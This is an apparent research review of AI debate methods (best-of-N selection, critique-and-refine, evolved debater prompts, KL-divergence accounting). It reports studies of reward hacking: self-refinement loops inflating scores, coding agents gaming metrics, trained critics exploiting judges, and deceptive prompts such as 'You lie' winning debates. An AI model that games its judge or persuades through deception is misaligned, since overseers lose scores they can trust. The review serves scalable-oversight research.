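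The strength of the judge may explain part of the difference. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer and a critic by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Adding a rebuttal helped when they stopped the judge from reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, but preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no advantage. Arcadia Alignment's judge answered in one token, which is closer to the weakened judge. But letting that judge reason on LiveCodeBench raised accuracy without a critic and changed little else, so the judge's lack of reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole rebuttal gain on that set.

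### Why optimizing the critic made no visible difference

On all three sets, proposer accuracy was almost the same with a Bo10 critic as with an unoptimized one, and selecting rebuttals also added little. This is the study's most surprising result, because the 2018 case for debate relies on both players trying as hard as they can to win.

On LiveCodeBench with rebuttals, a stronger critic seemed to help slightly when the proposer was also under strong selection. When Arcadia Alignment resampled the questions, solutions and critiques many times, the 95% confidence intervals were too wide to distinguish this gain from noise. Arcadia Alignment doesn't claim to have shown that critic optimization is useless, and the method has little power to detect such a gain. A weakly selected critic hardly changes the ranking of solutions, and the estimate for a strongly selected one is noisy because it depends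 on so few critiques. On two of the sets, accuracy with rebuttals was also close to its ceiling, so a better critic could add little.

The average hides differences between questions. On five of the ten LiveCodeBench problems, accuracy rose as the critic went from Bo1 to Bo10, because the selected critiques more often contained a numerical counterexample. On another problem, even the best critiques contained no working counterexample, and optimizing the critic lowered accuracy.

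One published transcript shows that persuasion and correctness can be only loosely connected, even when selection helps. The problem asks for the average number of steps that a random walk from the center of a star-shaped network needs to visit every point. The proposer guessed a formula that fit the one sample case. In a weak critique, the critic tested the formula on a star with two arms of length one and miscalculated the answer as 6, which agrees with the formula, so the solution kept a score of 0.59. In a stronger critique, the critic calculated 4 for the same star and declared the formula wrong, which lowered the score to zero.

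Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a successful counterexample. The formula does fail on that star, but the critique's arithmetic is wrong. The true answer is 5, because the walk reaches one tip in a single step, and each further pair of steps has an even chance of reaching the other tip, which adds four steps on average. The judge accepted the critique completely despite the error. Equally wrong arithmetic could lead the judge to reject a correct program. A researcher who finds that critic optimization helps should therefore check a sample of the winning critiques by hand before crediting the gain to better fault-finding.

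### Averaging critiques and choosing the worst one

The unoptimized critic in these experiments is also stronger than its name suggests. The procedure averages the judge's score over all 50 critiques of a solution, so a single misleading critique hardly affects the ranking. In the worked example, Bo3 chooses A 70% of the time with both critiques averaged, but would do so only 48% of the time if each solution were judged with one randomly picked critique from the same critic. Without a critic, the figure is 26%.

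A follow-up comment under Arcadia Alignment's post separated two effects of extra critiques. They can make the average steadier, or they can give the critic more chances to find the critique that lowers the score most. Averaging had a large effect. Choosing the most damaging critique had very little, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. Recent work had reported that simple majority voting does as well as more elaborate ways of combining a model's answers, so the commenter was surprised that combining judgments over debates did about 20 percentage points better here.

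A toy experiment with images supports the same conclusion. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a judge classified an image from 4 of its 36 cells, which optimized agents chose. With a frozen judge and a single agent, the accuracy of the agent's chosen class fell by between 3.1% and 22.8% across six datasets as optimization increased. With an opponent, accuracy stayed roughly flat. But debate never beat an agent with no selection ability by more than 2.9%, and such an agent in effect averages the judge's opinion over random cells. The opponent's main effect was to limit the accuracy lost to optimization, and it added little beyond this averaging.

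In the 2026 training runs, Kenton and colleagues paired each sampled solution with a single critique, which the judge read eight times. The noise from single critiques tends to cancel over many updates, but the proposer never receives a score averaged over 50 critiques. A researcher using nested best-of-N can reproduce this noisier condition without extra computation by scoring each solution on one random critique from the pool, and should report the results of both scoring methods. If the benefit of the critic shrinks sharply with one critique, much of that benefit came from averaging.

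### The remaining limits

Arcadia Alignment turned off Sonnet 4.6's reasoning to save money, which may have held the critic back. The critic had to search for a flaw in the same text that the judge would read. It often raised several objections and withdrew them before finding a real flaw, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it. A critic that could reason privately might present only the real flaw, and selecting among its critiques could work quite differently.

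The single-token judge also differs from the judge in training, which would probably reason before deciding. Sampling a reasoning judge eight times can replace the token probabilities, but it allows only nine possible scores. The formula then needs a rule for ties, such as splitting the tied items' combined weight equally.

The researchers did not test how much the results depend on the prompts, and they say that 28 questions are too few to support broad conclusions. They also considered a tree search that explores only promising branches, which would make deeper debates feasible. But the search would follow different branches for different proposer and critic strengths, so they could no longer compare all the strengths on one pool.

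### Could training succeed where selection shows nothing?

Arcadia Alignment claims that success under best-of-N is necessary but not sufficient for success under reinforcement learning. This matters most after a null result because, if the claim holds, a researcher can drop a set of rules that shows no gain under best-of-N without training debaters on it.

The researchers anticipate the objection that favoring the best of N samples resembles a single training step, while real training takes many. They reply that a training step changes the model's behavior only slightly, because it acts through the weights, whereas selection shows the favored outputs directly. This is a good reason to think that selection reveals which way the judge's verdicts initially push the model. It doesn't establish where hundreds of small steps would lead, because each step changes the distribution from which the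 next samples come.

An argument might reliably expose a common type of error even though the base critic writes it only once in 10,000 attempts. Arcadia Alignment's tree held 70,000 critiques, 2,500 per question, so the argument would appear about seven times. Each time, selection could use it against one solution to one question. A training run like that of Wells and colleagues, with 512 debates per step for 100 steps, would produce it about five times at the starting rate. But in training, each win makes the argument slightly more likely in later debates, including debates about other questions.

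Training can also build on a preference that is too weak to detect with best-of-N selection. Suppose half of the solutions are correct, and the judge scores a correct solution above a wrong one 52% of the time. Bo2 would raise accuracy from 50% to 51%, a gain too small to distinguish from zero in a study of 28 questions. Many training updates in the same direction might add up to a large gain if what the model learns on one question helps on the next.

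The null result on critic optimization is hard to reconcile with a result from real training. Kenton and colleagues report that, in preliminary runs with frozen critics, the proposer did no better than one trained on the judge's verdicts with no critic, and sometimes did worse. When the critic trained alongside the proposer, debate reduced overfitting to the judge. They concluded that training the two together is essential. Under best-of-N, a frozen critic brought nearly all of the benefit, and Arcadia Alignment detected no further gain from optimizing it.

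This is not a clean refutation, because the frozen-critic runs were preliminary, the paper gives no figures for them, and the models, tasks and judge differed. Arcadia Alignment had itself suggested that critic optimization might matter only once the proposer begins to overfit to the fixed critic, which would fit both results. Choosing from 50 ordinary drafts gives a proposer little chance to find answers that defeat a fixed critic, while a proposer in training can keep searching for them. If that explanation is right, the null result applies to light optimization and is weak evidence about whether a training run needs a trained critic.

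The "not sufficient" half has firmer support. In the Arcadia experiments, selecting the best of ten critiques did little harm on average. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the DeepMind paper, report that when they trained a critic without limiting critique length, it learned to exploit the judge and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. A researcher relying on the best-of-ten result would not have expected this.

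"Necessary" is therefore too strong as a general rule, and how much a failure under selection counts depends on its form. If accuracy falls while the win rate climbs, the judge prefers wrong answers that the model already writes, and it will favor them from the first step of training. That is a good reason to change the rules or the judge before training. If neither accuracy nor the win rate changes, this suggests that selection was too weak or that the judge's scores barely varied. If the win rate changes but accuracy doesn't, selection worked but did not favor correct solutions over wrong ones. This result is more informative, although a rare or gradual gain could still appear in training.

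Arcadia Alignment says it plans to compare its measure with full training runs, but it does not appear to have published such a comparison by early October 2026. The most useful comparison would train one proposer against a frozen critic and another against a critic that is also learning, because the evidence from sampling now conflicts with the evidence from training on this point. Both runs would use the same model, questions and judge as the sampling experiment.

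## Critique-and-refine and prompt optimization

Selection can only choose among arguments the model has already written. Critique-and-refine has the model write a new argument in response to criticism. Prompt optimization rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that win the most debates. Like selection, both methods leave the model's weights unchanged, but they can produce arguments that would almost never appear in sixteen samples from the original prompt.

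### How the 2024 debates used critiques

Khan and colleagues refined each argument in five steps.

1. Choose a draft by best-of-N. With N = 1 there is a single draft and nothing to choose.
2. Give this draft to a critic model that can read the story, and draw several critiques of at most 150 words and two bullet points each.
3. Ask a preference model whether each critique would help the debater, record the log-probability of "Y" for yes, and keep the critique with the highest score.
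4. Show the debater its draft and the chosen critique, and draw N rewrites.
5. Have the selection judge score the rewrites, and put the best one into the debate.

The number of calls to the debater and critic is 2 × N plus the number of critiques. A debater with N = 4 and eight critiques, which Khan and colleagues label Bo4 c8, makes 4 + 8 + 4 = 16 calls, the same as Bo16. Both also use 16 scoring calls. This count leaves out the longer prompts that rewriting requires and the spare drafts that replace arguments of the wrong length.

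In the published algorithm, the best rewrite replaces the draft even if the judge preferred the draft. With N = 1, the only rewrite enters the debate whatever its quality. Anyone repeating the procedure should add the original draft to the final pool, which takes almost no extra work and prevents a bad critique from making the argument worse by the judge's assessment.

### Refinement against selection

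Khan and colleagues report that refinement made debaters more persuasive than the unmodified model, but that best-of-N did better for the same number of calls. The results of individual matches in their tournament are more mixed. The table gives the refined debater's win rate, where c16 means sixteen critiques of a single draft.

| Match | Calls per argument | GPT-4-Turbo judge | Claude 2.1 judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo judge |
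|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, c16 against Bo1 | 18 against 1 | 50.4% | 50.6% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, c16 against Bo4 | 18 against 4 | 43.4% | 44.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, Bo4 c8 against Bo8 | 16 against 8 | 42.7% | 46.4% | 49.8% |
| Claude 2.1, c2 against Bo1 | 4 against 1 | 54.4% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Claude 2.1, c16 against Bo4 | 18 against 4 | 43.0% | 45.3% | 52.1% |
| Claude 2.1, Bo4 c8 against Bo8 | 16 against 8 | 49.1% | 53.0% | 56.0% |

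Two critiques helped Claude 2.1, but sixteen produced no detectable gain for GPT-4-Turbo when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. With the same judge, choosing the best of four drafts worked better than sixteen critiques for both models and used less than a quarter of the calls.

Bo4 c8 never debated Bo16 of the same model, so comparing them at an equal number of calls depends on the ratings. For GPT-4-Turbo, Bo16 ranked higher under all three judges. For Claude 2.1, Bo16 ranked higher only when the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, the model that had selected the arguments. Bo4 c8 ranked higher under the other two judges and in the ranking that pools all three.

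In every row of the table, the refined debater had a higher win rate under both held-out judges than under the selection judge. Weaker judges pull all win rates towards 50%, which explains some of the difference, but not the matches in which the refined debater goes from losing to winning. Part of best-of-N's lead may come from arguments that suit the selection judge in particular.

Refinement's higher win rate may also be due to length. In early experiments, refinement made arguments so much longer that Khan and colleagues could not tell whether they won more often because they were better or because the judge preferred long arguments. They enforced their word limit and also cut the critiques to two bullet points, because debaters given five tried to act on all of them and ignored the limit. Refined arguments still tended to be longer than the others within the permitted range.

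Khan and colleagues infer from the tournament results that generating a useful critique is harder than identifying a good argument. That is plausible, but the tournament doesn't separate the quality of the critiques from how they were selected and used. The preference model had no access to the story, so it could rate whether a critique sounded relevant but not whether the story supported it. The debater may also have rewritten its argument badly after a good critique. A researcher could separate these causes by scoring the same argument before and after rewriting, once with the top-rated critique and once with a random one.

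Refinement also produced more concessions, because a critic sometimes asked the debater defending the wrong answer for evidence that didn't exist. Khan and colleagues reduced these by restating the assigned answer in the rewriting prompt and telling the debater it could ignore parts of the critique. Debaters also sometimes mentioned the critique in their arguments, more often when defending the wrong answer. This gave the judge a clue that had nothing to do with the debate, so the researchers rejected any rewrite containing the word "critique".

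### Why rewriting has no simple KL formula

Best-of-N can make an argument at most N times as likely. If the base policy writes a certain argument once in a million drafts, Bo16 will produce it no more than 16 times in a million. Rewriting in response to a critique doesn't have this limit. If a critic quotes a sentence from the story that contradicts the opponent, the debater may use it in most of its rewrites, even if it would hardly ever have picked out that sentence unprompted.

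This makes the amount of optimization harder to measure. Write π(y) for the probability that the base policy produces argument y, and r(y) for the probability that the whole procedure ends with y. The KL divergence is the average, over refined arguments, of

ln r(y) − ln π(y)

To get ln π(y), the researcher feeds the refined argument back to the model under the original prompt and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. The other term, ln r(y), is hard to compute because r(y) is a sum over every draft and every critique that could have led to y. For best-of-N, the KL has a simple formula in N, which gives at most about 1.8 nats for Bo16. For rewriting, the KL can't be calculated from the number of rounds alone, because a debater that copies its draft unchanged stays at zero after any number of rounds, while one that follows a radical suggestion may move a long way in a single round.

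A shortcut that replaces r(y) with the probability of the rewrite given the one draft and critique that preceded it gives an upper bound on average, but the bound is often too loose to be useful. For the debater that copies its draft, the rewrite is almost certain given the draft and extremely improbable given only the question, so the estimate can exceed 100 nats when the true value is zero.

A more practical measure is the gap between the average log-probability of ordinary drafts and that of refined arguments, both computed under the original prompt. If the drafts average −150 and the refined arguments −170, the gap is 20 nats. This gap equals the KL divergence plus the change in entropy (how varied the arguments are), so it equals the KL divergence if refinement leaves the entropy unchanged and underestimates it if refinement makes the arguments more alike. Longer texts have lower log-probabilities,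 so the two sets should be similar in length. The researcher also needs access to the model's probabilities for a given text, which usually means using a model with open weights.

### What happens over many rounds

Khan and colleagues refined each argument only once. Repeating the cycle applies more optimization pressure, which can make the scores misleading, as an experiment with older models shows. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a model edit 23 college application essays for five rounds. A second copy of the model gave written feedback and scores from 1 to 10. Three human annotators then scored each version using the same rubric, without seeing the feedback or any other version of that essay.

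When GPT-3.5 played both roles, its scores climbed well above the human scores. Human scores fell in the last round, while the model's stayed high. The two sets of scores agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the model's scores were also inflated, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.

Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds each copy of the model could see. When the GPT-3.5 writer and judge saw the same number, the model's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one saw more rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

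They suggest that two copies of one model fall for the same shortcuts. That can't be the whole explanation, because a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones. The shared history seems to matter more than the shared weights. In a debate experiment, the judge that scores a refined argument should therefore see only the debate, not the critiques and earlier drafts. Khan and colleagues' selection judge already worked this way.

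The problem remains even when the score comes from running a program. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026), by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, studied agents that repeatedly rewrite code to raise an easy-to-compute performance measure. The measure improved without any gain on the real task in 73.8% of optimizations on KernelBench (GPU programs) and 46.8% on ALE-Bench (algorithms).

### Evolving the debaters' instructions

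A critique improves only the argument it addresses, while a better prompt can be reused for every question. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues evolved such prompts in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*. They used Qwen 2.5 models in every role and took their questions from the same story dataset as Khan and colleagues.

The researchers started with 35 short instructions, five in each of seven families such as rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. One of the deception prompts was "You lie". In each of 20 generations, a tournament rated the prompts, the researchers discarded the lower-rated half of each family, and a model wrote replacements based on the survivors. In the seventh family, which contained deliberately inept prompts, they discarded the best performers instead. Keeping the families separate stopped one style from taking over the population.

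As a baseline, a model wrote the same number of prompts, 385, from fixed examples and without learning from any debates. Excluding the inept family, the evolved prompts had an average Elo rating of 544, compared with 412 for the baseline prompts. If both sets were rated in one pool, an evolved prompt with that lead would be expected to win about 68% of debates against a baseline prompt. The evolved prompts were also more varied, with an average distance between them of 0.366, compared with 0.296 for the baseline. The baseline samples strategies rather than arguments, although Reedi and colleagues describe it as similar to best-of-N. The result therefore doesn't show that an evolved prompt would beat the best of sixteen arguments written under an ordinary prompt.

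Rising ratings over the generations also don't reliably show that the prompts improved. In a published example, the rating of the unchanged prompt "You try to manipulate" rose from 485 at the start to 628 in generation 15, which must have been because its opponents changed. By then, this four-word prompt was rated about as highly as the elaborate prompts beside it, which ranged from 619 to 645. The inept prompts probably contributed to the rise, since Elo ratings are relative and a family that keeps getting worse raises the ratings of all the others. Researchers could measure progress better by keeping a few fixed debaters in every tournament.

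In one example run with the 7B model, rationality led for most of the run and passed 750 Elo by generation 16, but deception overtook it in the last two generations. A researcher who had stopped at generation 15 might have concluded that the pressure to persuade favors sound reasoning. The switch could be noise, since it comes from a single run, but a stand-in for training needs to detect late changes like this.

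Unlike best-of-N, evolved prompts can also be used to test whether a strategy transfers to new questions. Reedi and colleagues compared prompts evolved to win with prompts evolved in pairs to help the judge find the right answer. They measured how much higher judge accuracy was on the training questions than on new ones. With the 7B model and three training questions, the gap was −2.3 percentage points for persuasion and 11.7 for truth. With 100 questions, the gaps were −0.4 and 0.2, and for the 32B model the comparison slightly favored truth. Persuasion's 13.9-point advantage comes from the three-question set, where each question counts for 33 points, so it is weak evidence about larger experiments.

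### Prompts compared with reinforcement learning

The best-known claim that prompt evolution can rival training comes from a paper outside the debate literature, *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduces an optimizer that runs the system on some examples, has a model describe in words what went wrong, and tests a revised prompt. The optimizer keeps several prompts that do well in different respects and combines the lessons from them.

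The GEPA paper compares its prompt optimizer with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards each sampled answer relative to other answers to the same question. GEPA learned faster and finished with a higher score than GRPO reached after 24,000 rollouts (complete attempts at a task). It also beat MIPROv2, the leading earlier prompt optimizer, by more than 10%, including a 12% accuracy gain on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition.

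For debate, this shows that changing the prompt can sometimes improve a score as much as a moderate training run. But a similar score doesn't imply similar behavior. GEPA improves a prompt using lessons that a model can put into words, while reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit that no model has described. Training may therefore exploit a weakness in the judge that prompt evolution misses because the reflecting model doesn't notice it.

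Two later papers, *Reflective Context Learning* (2026) and *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026), examine components of these methods, such as the evidence available to the reflecting model. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) combines prompt evolution with reinforcement learning. Reedi and colleagues propose the same combination for debate.

Before training their debaters, Wells and Velja's team also tried in-context reinforcement learning, in which a model reads its earlier attempts and their rewards and then tries again, with no change to its weights. The team reported in July 2026 that the debaters clearly reasoned about how to persuade the judge, but that the results felt qualitatively different from what real training would find. They gave no measurements, so this is an impression, but it comes from people who went on to train debaters.

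### When to refine

Best-of-N is the better default for predicting the effects of training. It uses less compute for the same gain in most of the matches above, and the researcher can calculate a limit on how far it shifts the debater's behavior. Refinement is worth adding when a larger N stops helping because all the drafts lack the same thing. In the human-judged debates of Khan and colleagues, where debaters used Bo16, the debater on the correct side chose evidence poorly in 67% of the wrong verdicts. If none of the sixteen drafts contains the decisive quotation, drawing sixteen more may not help, but a critic that searches the story could supply it.

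A fair test of refinement on top of selection would compare Bo4 c8 with Bo16 at matched lengths and under a held-out judge. It should include a third debater that rewrites its draft without a critique, since a second attempt might help by itself. If the test is meant to predict the results of training, it should also check whether the debater could have found the critic's contribution on its own. If the critic has information or abilities that the debater lacks, refinement may produce arguments that self-play training would never reach.

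## Measuring how much optimization best-of-N applies

KL divergence measures how far an optimization method moves the debater from its base policy, so it gives a common scale for comparing picking the best of sixteen drafts with a hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

### What KL divergence measures

Take an argument that the optimized debater wrote, and work out how many times more likely that debater was to write it than the base policy was. The natural logarithm of this ratio is positive if optimization made the argument more common and negative if it made the argument rarer. KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over the arguments that the optimized debater writes:

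KL = average of ln [p(y) / π(y)], with y drawn from p

Here p(y) is the optimized debater's probability of writing argument y, and π(y) is the base policy's. The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. If a debater wrote only the better half of its old arguments, each twice as often as before, the result would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

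### The formula for best-of-N

Suppose that the selection judge gives every possible argument a different score, and that F is the share of the base policy's drafts that score below argument y. Best-of-N outputs y if one of the N drafts is y and the other N − 1 all score lower. Any of the N drafts could be y, and each of the others scores lower with probability F. As long as y is rare enough not to turn up twice, this gives

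p(y) = N × F^(N−1) × π(y)

With N = 16, the best possible argument becomes 16 times as likely, while an argument of median quality becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

The KL divergence is therefore the average of ln N + (N − 1) ln F over the selected arguments. A random draft is equally likely to fall at any percentile, so the selected draft's F is the largest of N random numbers between 0 and 1. The chance that this largest number is below x is x^N, which makes the average of ln F equal to −1/N. Substituting this gives

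KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Selection makes some of the base policy's drafts more likely and all the others less likely. The last row of the table gives the share that become more likely.

| N | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL (nats) | 0.19 | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.17 | 5.9 | 10.0 |
| Drafts that become more likely | 50% | 37% | 17% | 6% | 0.7% | 0.02% |

For large N the formula is close to ln N − 1, so each further nat takes about e (2.7) times as many drafts. Going one nat beyond Bo16 takes about 45 drafts in total, and going two nats beyond takes about 125. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used up to 60,000 samples in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to study selection by reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences. Debate experiments use far fewer. The Bo20 proposers in Arcadia Alignment's study are at about 2.0 nats, and the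 Bo32 debaters of Khan and colleagues are at 2.5 nats per argument. Khan and colleagues' Bo4 and Bo32 debaters are less than two nats apart, so a flat stretch between them covers only a small increase in optimization.

The KL divergence depends on which policy's drafts it averages over. Averaging over the base policy's drafts instead of the selected ones would give 12.2 nats for Bo16, because the base policy often writes poor drafts that Bo16 almost never selects. Published KL figures for best-of-N and for trained models normally average over the optimized policy's outputs.

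### Limits of the formula

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the true KL. Its simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most make the better output certain, so the true KL never exceeds ln 2, while the formula's value keeps growing with N.

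They also show that the formula's error is at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability of the single most likely output, or 480 times that probability for Bo16. A debater that writes 100 words will almost never produce the same text twice. If no argument has a probability above one in a million, the formula is off by less than 0.0005 nats for Bo16.

The formula can be loose when answers are short. Beirami and colleagues found it loose even at N of around 20 when Gemma 9B answered questions like "What is the capital of France?" A proposer that picks a multiple-choice option or fills in a small grid may also give the same answer repeatedly, so the researcher should count the distinct answers in each pool. Beirami and colleagues offer a corrected estimate based on ε, the base policy's probability of the selected output. It matches the formula when N × ε is tiny and approaches ln(1/ε) when N × ε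 is large. The estimate tracked the true value closely in their numerical tests, but they have only conjectured that it is never too low on average.

Tied scores also make the formula overstate the shift, even when every draft is different. In the earlier example, one draft in ten contains a telling quotation. If the selection judge cares only about the quotation and picks at random among the drafts that have it, Bo16 shifts the debater's distribution by 1.42 nats, not the 1.84 the formula gives, and the shift cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.3 nats, for any N. A judge that scored drafts by tossing coins would produce a shift of zero. The formula therefore overstates the shift whenever scoring is partly random, as it is when a judge reasons before each verdict and reaches a different conclusion on a second reading.

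Near-duplicates are harder to notice because the formula may be exactly right about the text. Suppose the base policy makes one of five points, equally often, in countless different wordings. Selection can shift the debater's choice of point by at most ln 5, or 1.6 nats, and any further shift is in the phrasing. Someone studying debate strategies mostly cares about the choice of point, so it helps to read a few pools and count the different arguments in them.

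Some common steps move the debater further from the original model than the formula measures. Discarding drafts that break a length limit adds ln(1/w) nats, where w is the share of drafts that pass. If half the drafts pass, this adds 0.69 nats before selection begins. Changing the sampling temperature also changes the distribution, but the formula misses this because it measures only the distance from the distribution the drafts were sampled from.

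### Selecting in every round

A debater in a three-round debate writes three arguments, each in response to the transcript so far. The probability of all three is the product of their separate probabilities, so the logarithms add up, and three rounds of selection can produce up to three times the KL of one round. Beirami and colleagues prove more generally that when a model selects each block of its output before continuing to the next, the KL is at most the formula's value times the average number of blocks.

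Using Bo16 in each of three rounds can thus shift one debater's distribution by up to 5.5 nats, and if both sides select, the distribution of whole transcripts can shift by up to 11 nats. Selecting once among complete debates would take about 670 debates to reach 5.5 nats, while selecting round by round takes 48 drafts. The two procedures would favor different arguments, because only selection among complete debates can favor an opening for how it helps in the third round.

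A KL figure therefore needs to be labeled as per argument or per debate. If a trained debater has moved 5 nats over three rounds, the comparable figure for Bo16 is 5.5 nats per debate, rather than 1.84 nats per argument. In the training experiment that Radhakrishnan describes in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, each side wrote only one argument, so the per-argument figure is the right one.

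### Win rate as a second yardstick

KL measures how far the debater has moved from its original policy, but not whether the change affects the judge's decision. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that don't affect its score, and that a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behavior. A second measure is how often the selected argument beats a newly sampled, unselected one.

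The advantage from best-of-N sampling is simple to calculate in the ideal case where the judge ranks all arguments on one fixed scale, without noise or ties. Of N + 1 drafts, the best-of-N debater gets N and its opponent gets one. Each draft is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent holds the best one with probability 1/(N + 1). The best-of-N debater therefore wins with probability N/(N + 1), or odds of N to 1, which is a lead of 400 × log10 N Elo points. For N = 16, the win probability is 94% and the lead is 482 points. By the same reasoning, Bo16 should beat Bo4 with probability 16/(16 + 4), or 80%.

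Best-of-N wins against the base policy almost as often as any method could at the same KL. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) derives the highest win rate against the base policy that any method can reach at a given KL. At the KL of Bo2, this optimum is 67.6%, compared with 66.7% for Bo2, and at the KL of Bo16 the gap is about a hundredth of a percentage point. So if a trained debater has the same KL as Bo16 but wins less often against the base policy, part of its KL comes from changes that this judge does not reward.

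Khan and colleagues measured gains far below the ideal. The table compares four of the win rates given earlier, under the GPT-4-Turbo judge, with the ideal win rates.

| Match | Ideal win rate | Measured win rate | Ideal Elo lead | Measured Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Bo16 against Bo1 | 94.1% | 77.4% | 482 | 214 |
| Claude 2.1, Bo4 against Bo1 | 80.0% | 59.9% | 241 | 70 |
| Claude 2.1, Bo16 against Bo4 | 80.0% | 55.6% | 241 | 39 |
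| GPT-4-Turbo, Bo16 against Bo4 | 80.0% | 53.4% | 241 | 24 |

Measured by the odds of winning, choosing from sixteen drafts helped GPT-3.5-Turbo as much as ideal selection from 3.4 drafts would, and choosing from four helped Claude 2.1 as much as ideal selection from 1.5. The comparison is rough because the Bo1 debaters used a lower temperature and each debate involved three selections instead of one. The extra selections should have widened the lead over Bo1, so the real shortfall from ideal selection may be larger.

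Part of the gap arises because the ideal figure assumes that both arguments come from the same pool, while debaters defend opposite answers. On some questions, the judge will pick the same answer whichever drafts it sees, so each debater wins once when they swap sides. If 70% of questions were like this and selection worked perfectly on the rest, Bo16 would beat Bo1 only 63% of the time.

Noise in the judge's scores also reduces how much selection improves quality. Gao and colleagues analyze a toy case in which each score is the true quality plus independent random noise. If quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of the rise in score is a rise in quality. For Bo16, quality then improves by 1.25 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 under a noiseless judge. If the noise is a fixed quirk of the judge, such as a preference for a certain turn of phrase, the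 debater still moves by the full 1.84 nats, and its win rate holds up as long as the same judge gives the verdict. The win rate suffers only under a held-out judge that doesn't share the quirk.

The opponent's replies reduce the gain further, because the arguments were selected against a dummy sentence instead of those replies. Radhakrishnan considered an alternative closer to self-play training, drawing N arguments for each side and keeping those that won the most pairings, but found that the dummy worked well enough.

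### Estimating KL for a trained debater

Training has no counterpart to the formula in N, so researchers estimate the KL from samples.

1. Draw arguments from the trained debater on questions that were not in its training set, and do not select among them.
2. For each argument, add up the log-probabilities that the trained model gives to its tokens.
3. Feed the same prompt, transcript and argument to the base model, and add up its log-probabilities for the same tokens.
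4. Subtract the base model's total from the trained model's, and average the differences over all the arguments.

If an argument has a log-probability of −140 under the trained model and −146 under the base model, it contributes 6 nats to the KL estimate. The difference can be negative for individual arguments, and with few samples even the average can be negative, although the true KL is never negative.

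If r is the base model's probability for a token divided by the trained model's, replacing −ln r with r − 1 − ln r reduces this noise. The added term, r − 1, averages zero over the trained model's samples, so the estimate stays correct on average, and no token can contribute a negative amount. Schulman tested this on pairs of bell curves in a 2020 post, *Approximating KL Divergence*. When the true KL was 0.005 nats, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for the plain log-ratio and 1.4 times for the modified version. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value would take about 40,000 samples with the plain log-ratio and 200 with the modified one. At 0.5 nats, the two had nearly equal standard deviations. The modification therefore works best when it is applied to each token, where the two models usually differ little, and the results are summed over the argument.

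A researcher with full access to both models can get an even better estimate by using the estimator in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025). It compares the two models' complete next-token distributions at each position of a sampled argument, so the comparison doesn't depend on which token was sampled there.

All of these methods require samples from the trained debater itself. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the modified calculation still gives a nonnegative number on tokens from any other source, but that number no longer estimates the KL. A researcher can easily make this mistake by applying best-of-N to a trained debater and then scoring only the winning arguments. The correct total for that combination is the best-of-N formula plus the average log-ratio of the trained model to the base model over the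 selected arguments.

Private reasoning also complicates the measurement. If the debater reasons before it writes, the probability of the argument alone is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could have led to it, which is infeasible to compute. The joint probability of the reasoning and the argument is practical to compute, and using it gives an upper bound on the KL for the argument.

Step 3 is often impossible through an API, because it requires the base model's probability for text that another model wrote. The top-five token probabilities available to Khan and colleagues were enough to read a judge's "A" or "B", but not to score an argument. Tokens that training has made much more common contribute the most to the KL, and they are also the most likely to fall outside the base model's top five.

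### What to report when KL is unavailable

Researchers can compute the formula for best-of-N without access to probabilities, so they can always report it as an upper bound. Readers also need the number of selections per debate, the temperature, the share of drafts that passed any filter, and how often scores tied. The average gain in the selection judge's score, in standard deviations of the unselected drafts' scores, shows how much selection achieved by that judge's measure.

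When a trained debater's probabilities aren't available, the best substitute is to run matches between it and its own base model at Bo1, Bo4, Bo16 and Bo64. The N at which the trained debater wins half the time measures how persuasive it is to a particular judge. A researcher should find this N with both the judge used in training and a held-out judge. If the trained debater matches Bo64 under the training judge but only Bo4 under the held-out one, most of what it learned is specific to the training judge. This equivalent N should not go into the KL formula, because a trained debater can match Bo16's win rate after moving much further from the base policy than the 1.84 nats the formula gives for N = 16.

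## Comparing best-of-N and reinforcement learning at equal KL

Gao and colleagues provided the main evidence that reinforcement learning moves a model further from its starting point than best-of-N does for the same gain. In 2022, they ran both methods against the same reward models. They studied ordinary responses to instructions, not debates, but debate researchers rely on their results when they argue that best-of-N previews training.

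### The experiment with a gold reward model

Measuring how true quality changes under optimization would have required a great many human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as true quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses from the language model they planned to optimize, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as the preferred one.

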